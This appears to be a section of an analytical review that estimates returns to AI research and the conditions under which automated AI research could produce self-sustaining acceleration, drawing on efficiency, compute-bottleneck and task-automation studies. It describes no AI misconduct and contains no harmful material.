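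Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where those gains came from. The 2024 study implied that pretraining had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with and without particular innovations, and found that in small training runs these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that the innovations they did not test add less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gain came from changes that save more computation in larger training runs. With those included, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, of which only a factor of about 2.6 did not depend on scale. Spread over 11 years, that factor is growth of about 9% a year.

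An r of 0.10 is therefore too pessimistic for a company that already trains very large models, because it leaves out gains the company can use. It is more useful as a warning about how much past progress relied on growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same research for a less extreme comparison, in which pretraining efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. With the same growth in staff, r would be about 0.5 at small scale and 1.1 at the largest.

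A longer series also suggests that progress on small models has been faster than 9% a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year, which gives an r of 1.1.

Measures that include the later stages of training give higher values. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that all software improvements together reduce the computation needed for training 3.5-fold a year, which gives an r of about 1.5. That estimate is very uncertain, and the 95% range Tadepalli reports for it would put r anywhere from 0.8 to 4.2. For the tenfold figure, Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, a February 2026 article in a newsletter that publishes its authors' informal views.

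The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which finds that the least training computation used to reach a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. This measures how little computation a company needs to match what others have already done. A follower can copy published methods or train its model on a stronger model's answers, so catching up may be much easier than making the original advance. An r of 3.2 to 4.8 would therefore be a poor guide to research at the frontier.

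### The measure that acceleration requires

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration concerns running efficiency, and the adjusted price of running a model is the closest measure of that in the table. It comes from Tadepalli's main source, *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. They tracked the falling price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. To limit the effect of competition on prices, they used only models whose weights are public. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, about 1.3-fold a year, which left a gain of 3.2-fold a year.

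The 90% range for this gain is 1.5- to 6.8-fold a year, which corresponds to an r between 0.5 and 2.2. The estimate is based on a small number of models over about a year and a half, and it varies with the score the models have to reach. Without the adjustments, the measured fall in the price of a fixed level of performance is much larger, at 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

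Neither adjustment removes savings that came from extra training. A company can train a small model for longer so that it matches a larger one but costs less to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the running cost tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation. AI researchers with a fixed stock of hardware could not keep improving efficiency this way, so the 3.2-fold figure may overstate what research alone achieved.

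Tadepalli gives the price figure half the weight in the pooled estimate and splits the other half equally among pretraining, scale-independent gains, and computer vision. Leaving out the scale-independent gains would raise r from 1.07 to 1.26, and using the price figure alone would raise it to 1.36. The pooled estimate is therefore close to one partly because of the weights.

Tadepalli takes some reassurance from the similar rates for training and for running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critique from February 2026, lists three figures that seem to agree: a halving of training computation every eight months, for pretraining up to 2023; an informal guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and a threefold yearly gain based on the prices of running public models in 2024 and 2025. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than three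 measurements of the same thing would provide.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues from experience, without detailed evidence, that a large part of the gains comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, measures of research effort should include the work of producing and selecting data. If that work has grown faster than staff numbers, the usual estimates of r are too high. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering poor text out of pretraining data was probably a one-off gain, but that AI could help produce data for later stages of training. There are hardly any public figures on how much companies spend on data.

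### How fast research effort has grown

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading companies grow two- to threefold a year. With Tadepalli's pooled efficiency figure, twofold growth gives an r of 1.3 and threefold growth an r of 0.8. These estimates count all employees, so if researchers are a shrinking share of the staff, research effort has grown more slowly than total staff and r is higher.

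Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23% a year. Using that rate instead would raise r to more than 4. The right figure is probably between the two, because leading companies use outside ideas, but much outside research does little to make their models more efficient.

Computing power for experiments has grown faster than staff. If research effort includes this computing power, with about two thirds of the weight, effort grows 3.2-fold a year and r falls to 0.8. Tadepalli leaves experimental computing power out of the main estimate because the model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers.

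The periods do not match either. The staff figures begin in late 2022, while the pretraining figures cover 2012 to 2023. If research effort grew by only 50% a year in that earlier period, for example, the pretraining figure would give an r of 2.4 instead of 1.15. Tadepalli acknowledges the mismatch, which also affects the price figure, though less severely.

Staff numbers are also becoming a worse measure of effort as AI takes on more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose software efficiency now grows tenfold a year, but AI assistance also doubles what each employee can do every year. Counting that assistance, research effort grows about 4.7-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and r is 1.5 instead of 2.7. Faster progress in 2025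 and 2026 would therefore not by itself show that returns to research have risen.

Efficiency has been harder to measure since 2024 because companies have published little about the computation behind their models. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to release figures on training computation and on how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems.

### Which ranges include one

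The ranges for Stockfish, computer vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming all include 1, as do the ranges from Tadepalli and from Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Two ranges are entirely above 1. The range for SAT solvers starts at 1.3, but it is based on a rough growth rate for software that is not AI. Ho and Whitfill's range for language models starts at 1.07, but their other measure of effort gave a value just below 1.

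The researchers agree that the evidence is inconclusive. Epoch AI concludes that its software estimates are compatible with an explosion but not strong evidence for one. Ho and Whitfill think researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of existing data. Tadepalli warns against treating the share of simulations that end in acceleration as a probability.

In Tadepalli's simulations, the missing figure that matters most is the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces self-sustaining acceleration, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

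## Whether experiments and computing power set the limit

Most estimates of r for AI compare progress with growth in the number of researchers. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and companies have probably added chips faster than staff. An estimate based on staff alone therefore overstates how much progress came from adding researchers, because some of it came from running more experiments. If AI systems took over research while the number of chips stayed fixed, the number of experiments might stop growing.

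### Counting experiments as an input

Suppose that software efficiency triples every year, staff grow 2.3-fold and experimental compute grows 3.3-fold. The last figure is the growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world's total stock of AI chips, because companies don't publish figures for experiments alone. Counting only staff,

r = ln 3 / ln 2.3 = 1.32

If staff and experiments contribute equally to research effort, the growth of effort is the average of the two:

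r = ln 3 / (½ · ln 2.3 + ½ · ln 3.3) = 1.08

If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles only one of the two inputs, so research effort rises by 41%, or half a doubling. Each doubling of AI researchers then leads to half of 1.08, or 0.54, doublings of efficiency. Progress would therefore slow down, rather than speed up as in the first calculation.

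Equal weights are only an illustration. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, each input's weight equals its share of spending. They cite one estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and another that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If experiments have a weight of two thirds, r is 1.02 and the figure for AI labour alone is 0.34.

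Chan and colleagues work through a fast scenario in which progress becomes ten times as fast within a year and a half, but they leave out limits on computing power for simplicity. The same correction, giving experiments half the weight, would reverse this result by cutting their λ for AI labour from 1.40 to 0.70, well below their β of 1.01.

### When better software makes experiments cheaper

The figure of 0.54 assumes that fixed hardware means a fixed number of experiments. But many AI experiments consist of training a model, and more efficient training lets the same chips train more models of a given quality. If doubling A doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, research effort also doubles, and progress accelerates whenever r is above one. The r that counts both inputs still applies, so the example is only just above the threshold, at 1.08 instead of 1.32.

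This reply holds only if the computing power needed per experiment falls almost as fast as the computing power needed per AI researcher. The first depends largely on how efficiently models train, and the second on how efficiently they run. Suppose each doubling of A doubles the number of AI researchers but multiplies the number of experiments by only 2^m. With equal weights on researchers and experiments and an r of 1.08, progress accelerates only if m is above about 0.85.

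More efficient training also doesn't allow more experiments if they have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. Suppose a company uses as much computing power for experiments as for its final training run, and an experiment is informative only if it is at least 1% as large as that run. The company can run at most 100 informative experiments. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, the final model and the test models all improve, but the limit is still 100. The company could run more experiments by testing ideas on models no better than last year's, but it would have to trust that the results carry over to better ones.

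Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might get better at it.

### How easily thinking replaces experiments

The example is a special case because its weights stay at one half however many AI researchers there are. In general, how much extra labour helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input replaces another. AI researchers might need fewer experiments if they design them more carefully, predict the results, or get more information out of each one. If they can do this easily, σ is above one. If every idea eventually needs a large test, σ is below one, and experiments become a bottleneck.

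The table shows how research effort changes when AI labour grows and the number of experiments stays fixed. Effort starts at 1, and both inputs have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | A million times | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | β below zero |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | β below zero |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | r above 2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | r above 1 |

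When σ is below one, even unlimited labour can raise effort only up to a limit. Progress can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, but with a negative β, a fixed team of human researchers could also produce accelerating progress. Whitfill and Wu, who derive these conditions, find that fairly implausible.

The ceiling can still be high. With equal weights, it is twice the initial effort if σ is 0.5, 16 times if σ is 0.8, and 512 times if σ is 0.9. So if σ is slightly below one and the number of experiments is fixed, progress would not keep accelerating, but its pace could still jump temporarily by a large amount.

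### Evidence from four companies

If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use σ% more computing power per researcher. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The data contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database and the price of computing power from the rates cloud providers charge for chips. They took wages from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

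Whitfill and Wu tried two versions of the model. In the first, the inputs are researchers and raw computing power, and the estimated σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.66, after allowing for errors in the data). In the second, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimated σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.42). A negative σ is impossible in the model, so they interpret this result as a σ close to zero. Both estimates are more than two standard errors from one, the first above it and the second below.

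The versions give different results because raw computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The largest models grew so much that an experiment near their size cost more, even though each chip-hour cost less. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power. If raw computing power is the right input, companies shifted spending toward it as it became cheaper, which suggests that it replaces researchers easily. If near-frontier experiments are the right input, the share grew despite their rising price, which suggests that researchers cannot replace them.

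The statistical argument against the first version is that accounting for the size of the largest models completely changes the estimate, which should not happen if that version were correct. But the second version depends on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research computing power, so they used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

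The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so although the second version explains 98% of the variation in the data, part of that fit is automatic. The one-third ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments, although the two figures may define research differently. If the true ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly distorted, though a constant error in the ratio would not affect it.

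Companies may also have hired researchers and bought chips for a shared reason other than prices, such as a promising new method. The data also cover only human researchers, in numbers that companies could hire, and not the millions of AI researchers that automation might provide. The study shows that the estimate of σ depends heavily on how an experiment is defined, but it does not establish whether σ is above or below one.

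### Gains that depended on larger training runs

Growing computing power may have inflated estimates of r in another way, because some of the measured software progress would not have happened without larger training runs.

In the current version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain in pretraining efficiency, down from 6,930-fold in an earlier version. Changes that save more computation in larger training runs contributed a factor of about 1,300.

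Only two changes make up the factor of 1,300. The larger was the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM. In small training runs, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this advantage to 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023. The other change, a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data, contributed a factor of 3.7 by 2023.

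The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), so the figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the models tested. The two changes would still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in how the designs scale were off by 25% in either direction. The study stops in 2023. It may also have compared the Transformer with poorly tuned LSTMs, since few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs.

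If these results are right, measured progress can continue without any new algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two.

Chan and colleagues conclude that this probably makes existing estimates of r too high for a world in which computing power stops growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the size of the effect, using higher estimates of the gains than the current version of Chan and colleagues' paper. In those estimates, efficiency doubled about every seven months for the largest models between 2017 and 2025, but only every 13 months for training runs of a fixed size. With a doubling time of 13 months, r in the earlier example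 falls from 1.08 to 0.63, which is too low for acceleration even if better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Nearly all the progress at that fixed size came from the switch to the Transformer, which companies cannot repeat.

These figures cover only pretraining. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and this kind of training seems to work poorly in small models. Forethought thinks the method's benefits probably depend on scale too, but finds no conclusive evidence.

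Cunningham and colleagues offer a reply. They first describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute, T, to use them:

capability = min(A, T) · T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 has no effect until T also grows. If hardware stayed fixed, AI systems could keep discovering better algorithms without becoming more capable.

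But researchers may have found algorithms of this kind because companies were scaling up. A company that expects to have four times as much computing power next year has little reason to look for methods that work best in small runs. If its hardware were fixed, it would have good reason to look for them, as university laboratories with small budgets already do, and its researchers might find improvements that they had little reason to seek before. Data from a period of rapid scaling cannot test this reply, because the leading companies were not working under a fixed limit.

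Forethought adds that larger training runs may open up new sets of algorithms to discover. AI that began improving itself with much more computing power than companies have today might therefore find many improvements, even if few remained at smaller scales. This makes past rates of progress a less reliable guide to future progress, which could be faster or slower.

The two changes also provide evidence on whether small experiments are enough. A small test would have understated the Transformer's advantage about 45-fold, but it would still have shown that the Transformer was better. Small tests were less informative about the rule for balancing model size and data. The old and new rules performed about equally well at the scales where researchers had tested the old one, and the new rule did better only in larger runs. Researchers had extrapolated the old rule from experiments that were partly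 too small.

### Choosing better experiments

If AI systems choose experiments better than people do, they can learn more from the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this skill on eight research tasks, including selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The tested model proposes experiments and interprets the results. A second AI system, the same one in every test, writes and runs the code, so the tested model's coding ability doesn't affect its score.

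Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions without AI help in choosing experiments. They used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. If a model needs 20 hours of computation to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours, it has a compute multiplier of 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested, with an average multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

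A multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as chips that run each experiment 2.3 times as fast. So if AI gets better at choosing experiments as its software improves, effective experimental compute can grow on fixed hardware. That would weaken the bottleneck even if σ is low.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into Cunningham and colleagues' model, which measures AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. In that model, progress sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the increase at 9%, based on reported productivity gains. The recent trend in *TasteVal* would by itself make experimental compute about 15% more effective per point. If AI did all the research, adding this effect would put the model above the threshold for most plausible values of the other inputs. If a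 third of research spending still went to people, the threshold would be much harder to reach, and it would be impossible to reach if experiments took up more than about 30% of spending.

This calculation assumes that a skill measured on one chip carries over to research at leading companies. The tasks have fast and reliable scoring, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models in four tasks, the models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more, although with so few tasks the fall could be due to chance. Real research also involves choosing which problems to work on, which the test doesn't measure.

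The compute multiplier measures how quickly a model matches a given result, not how good its final result is. Final scores, measured relative to the experts, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component new to the research literature. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. The best human experts took care to rule out luck, but Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

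The test may also understate what AI can do, because a larger budget might improve Opus 5.5's results. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including computing power, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Still, the tests can't show whether models would be equally good at choosing experiments close to the scale of the largest models, where a bottleneck is most likely.

### Measuring the trade-off directly

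The survey of research managers that Cunningham and colleagues propose could measure σ as well as λ, because it asks about doubling researchers and computing power separately as well as together. If λ is 0.7 and the two inputs are equally important, doubling researchers alone should speed up progress by 22% when σ is 0.5, 27% when σ is 1, and 30% when σ is 2.

Few managers could tell 27% from 30%. Asking about ten times as many researchers would work better, because the corresponding answers of 52%, 124% and 179% are further apart. But a manager who has never led a team that grew tenfold on the same computing budget would be guessing. That is a reason to prefer the randomised experiments that Cunningham and colleagues also propose. Using AI labour in them would make large changes affordable and test the kind of labour that matters for automation.

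Researchers outside the companies have already run some related experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report one in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found speedups cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. This suggests that adding AI labour may soon achieve little, at least for current agents on this task. But the results come from a single run, and the spending covered both the agents' thinking and their experiments, so the results do not give a value for σ.

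*TasteVal* includes a test that comes closer. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, instead of waiting for the results. Its compute multiplier rose by 38%, with a 95% range from a 14% fall to a 118% rise. At that estimate, the extra thinking replaced about 28% of the computation it had needed to reach the same scores. The total cost rose by 53%.

This is the kind of substitution σ describes. Estimating σ would require repeating the test with many amounts of thinking, to see how quickly the computation saved by each increase shrinks. Companies would also have to run the test on much larger models, because thinking may replace small experiments more easily than large ones.

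## How AI differs from extra human researchers

Estimates of r treat AI systems as additional researchers. In the Jones equation, research effort S is a single total, so enough weak researchers are equivalent to one strong one. The equation therefore implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, who gives this example, finds that implausible. A λ below one makes extra effort less useful, but a large enough group of students would still outperform any expert.

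### Where adding up fails

Counting researchers as a simple total introduces little error when the workforce changes slowly. If average ability halves over several decades, as Ekerdt and Wu estimate it did in the United States, some researchers can still do the hardest work. But copies of an AI system all have the same limits. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems of 2023 could complete only AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, while today's systems complete tasks that take hours to days. A million copies of a 2023 system would have finished many short tasks but probably no day-long ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

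Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty built this limit into a 2026 model that compares research to picking apples. AI systems can reach apples only up to a certain height. Adding more of them clears the lower branches sooner, but only a more capable system can reach higher. This fits METR's NanoGPT experiment, in which AI agents soon ran out of easy speedups. Tadepalli points out that the model treats AI labour as abundant, so it leaves out the limit on how many AI researchers a company can afford to run.

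Counting AI as extra researchers can also undervalue it, because thinking faster is better than having more colleagues. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers raise the growth rate only 3.2-fold. If the same researchers and their experiments all became ten times as fast, they would do a year's work in about five weeks, so the growth rate would rise tenfold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold boost from AI to a "time warp bubble" in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people. In practice, experiments do not speed up as much as thinking does, so the real gain lies between these two cases.

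### Tasks for people and tasks for AI

Tadepalli's October 2026 model replaces the single total with many research tasks. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. The model holds the number of researchers and the stock of hardware fixed.

Within a task that AI can do, effort adds up, so if a company's chips can run the equivalent of 50 researchers on the task, they achieve as much as 50 people. Effort on one task cannot fully replace effort on another, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one. For example, a surplus of finished code cannot fully make up for a shortage of good ideas about what to code.

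The human-only tasks therefore set a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers there are:

ceiling = (number of people) · (human-only share)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the same people could achieve without AI.

| Human-only share of tasks | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 370 |
| 1% | 100 | 134,000 |

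If σ is zero, research needs every task in fixed proportions. When AI automates half of the tasks, people can spend twice as long on the other half, so research effort can at most double. With a σ of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, plentiful AI work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce human work, so the limit is higher.

### Two conditions

Better technology does two things in this model. It lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and it reduces the human-only share. Suppose that A is running efficiency, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, and that a 1% rise in A shrinks the human-only share by μ% (mu). Progress on fixed inputs then keeps accelerating only if

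λ > β and λ · μ / (1 − σ) > β

The first condition is the familiar one, that r must be above one. The second is that λμ/(1−σ) must be above β. When A rises by 1%, the ceiling on research effort rises by μ/(1−σ)%, which raises the highest possible growth rate by λ times as much, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas lowers it by β%. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and σ is 0.61, μ has to be above about 0.33, which means that each doubling of efficiency must automate at least a fifth of the work that people still do.

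Neither kind of progress can make up for a lack of the other. If efficiency keeps improving but the human-only share gets stuck at 10%, research effort can rise up to 370-fold. That would bring a long burst of progress, but people would then become the bottleneck and growth would fade.

Suppose instead that AI takes over more and more tasks but does not become more efficient. A company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 9,000 more. Its total effort can never exceed that of 10,000 researchers, because automating another task only divides the same chips among more tasks. A workforce of fixed size can't sustain even constant growth if β is above zero.

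Most earlier models assume full automation. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but progress can accelerate without limit if the share of tasks they do shrinks fast enough.

### Using task length to measure automation

Nobody outside the AI companies has a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it publishes only totals. Tadepalli uses the length of tasks instead of such a list.

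METR tests AI systems on tasks that skilled people have also attempted. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli assumes that a system can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The automated share of research is then the fraction of research hours that people spend on tasks shorter than the horizon.

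Estimating how much research AI automates as its time horizon grows requires knowing how research hours divide between short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes a Pareto tail, the same distribution Kortum used for techniques, and estimates its index at 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human work, whatever the starting point. If people still did half of the work, their share would fall to 20% after one doubling and to 8% after two.

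The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Part of that growth came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if hardware were fixed, so Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth to better software. At that rate, software alone reduces the human-only share by about 69% a year. Given how fast research effort has grown, the second condition requires the share to fall by about 28% a year. In logarithms, the software-driven rate of decline is 3.45 times the required rate, so automation appears to be much faster than the condition requires.

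The data behind this margin are limited. They include 96 tasks with measured human times, only 15 of which took longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can take months. Tadepalli fits the tail to tasks longer than four hours. If the cut-off is one hour instead, each doubling of the horizon automates 30% of the remaining work, and the ratio falls from 3.45 to about 1.4. Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks, so Tadepalli borrows a value from a model of AI and economic growth. With the one-hour cut-off and a σ of zero, the ratio is about 0.5.

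METR's tasks are also tidier than real research because they have a clear scope and are scored automatically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Chan and colleagues report that AI did 1% of Anthropic's total research and development work autonomously in March 2026, with people supervising only at a high level, and 26% by August. The share not done autonomously therefore fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a rate that would halve it in a year. If software again accounts for 46% of the change, this rough check gives a ratio of about 0.96 instead of 3.45, just below the threshold.

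This figure probably understates the trend. AI had only begun to complete such work, and each further gain of 25 percentage points would remove a larger fraction of the work that remains. Also, work that needs close supervision is not necessarily work that only people can do. But the check shows that the second condition is less secure than the task-length data suggest.

### How often both conditions hold

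Tadepalli's simulation draws the inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of the draws and the automation condition in 85%, but both hold at once in fewer than 56%.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the automation condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

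The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published estimates, and Tadepalli does not read it as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The published estimates are noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research. Different but equally reasonable ranges would give a different share.

Tadepalli is more confident in another result, that efficiency is the tighter of the two conditions in 80% of draws. This confidence is reasonable because the growth of research effort, one of the most uncertain inputs, affects both conditions equally and so cancels out when we ask which is tighter. But the comparison still depends on the task-length data. With the ratio of 0.96 from Anthropic's totals, the automation condition would be slightly tighter than the efficiency condition, which has a central ratio of 1.07.

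According to Tadepalli, a government could prevent an explosion by lowering the returns on efficiency. At the central estimate of those returns, a cut of about 6% would be enough, no matter how fast automation advanced. But the estimate's 95% range extends to 2.52, and at that value the returns would have to fall by 60%. A government could not know in advance how large a cut it needed.

### AI that chooses research better than people

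The simulation leaves out computing power for experiments, which the previous section showed could reverse the result. It also can't describe a world in which AI does all the research, because the human-only share never reaches zero. The most important omission is AI that is better than any human at choosing what to research.

In Tadepalli's model, the automated share covers tasks that both people and AI can do. If AI becomes much better than the best human at one of these tasks, efficiency in the model rises on that task alone. With a σ of 0.61, doubling efficiency on one of ten equally important tasks raises total research effort by only about 6%.

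This is probably far too little for choosing research directions. Suppose a company runs 100 experiments a month and five lead to improvements. If an AI system chose experiments well enough that ten led to improvements, progress would double with the same chips and the same amount of coding. Better choices make all the other work more valuable, but the model treats choosing as one more task whose benefit is limited by the others. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model excludes an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which is central to the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

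There is some evidence that AI is getting better at such choices. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions its researchers and models made during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models Anthropic released in 2025. Claude Opus 5.5's results on *TasteVal* also suggest improvement. Both tests concern the choice of a next step or an experiment, not a whole research programme. They still suggest that the omission makes Tadepalli's model too pessimistic about acceleration, while leaving out experimental compute makes it too optimistic.

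### A condition for partial automation

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to divide research into tasks. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three responses:

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The condition depends on three quantities. The first is r, the second is how much more effective research becomes as AI gets more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI gets as its software becomes more efficient. Here, A is training efficiency. The condition applies at any stage of automation, because the second quantity is small when AI helps only a little and grows as AI takes on more of the work.

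Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In data on past models, multiplying training computation by e (about 2.7) is associated with a gain of about 6.5 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set r to one, their rough estimate.

The condition is then 1 × (response of effort) × 6.5 > 1, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which double research effort, and the extra effort eventually doubles efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet the condition.

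To measure the effect, Cunningham and colleagues looked at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The product of the three responses is then 0.56, so each doubling of efficiency leads to only about half of another doubling.

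This conclusion depends on r. At Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.89, the bar falls to 1/(1.89 × 6.5), or about 8% per point, and the observed 9% is enough. The conclusion reverses at an r of about 1.8, well inside the range of published estimates. But Ho and Whitfill's other measure of research effort gave an r just below one, so their work doesn't settle which side of the threshold r falls on.

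The 9% is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Even a correct figure for staff would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because researchers' work is only one input. If staff account for a third of research spending, making them four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6.

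| Gain over 16 points | Extra research effort per point | Product if r = 1 | Product if r = 1.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort doubles | 4% | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Research effort quadruples | 9% | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| Only staff productivity quadruples | 3% | 0.19 | 0.35 |

The last row best fits how Cunningham and colleagues define research effort, and it is far below the threshold for both values of r.

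However, an average since early 2025 may be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the first ten of the 16 points raised research effort by half and the last six raised it to four times its original level, the average would still be 9% per point. But the response over the last six points would be about 16% per point, enough to meet the condition even with an r of one. It is therefore as important to measure how the response changes as to measure its average.

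Meeting the condition for a while would not guarantee lasting acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two steps, each of which uses half of the computation, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI makes that step 1,000 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. Progress could speed up sharply and then stall until AI learned to improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are likely because AI should help most where it can check results easily. Checking whether a model runs faster is easy, whereas judging a new design for the model takes a lot of resources.

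### Faster progress at Anthropic

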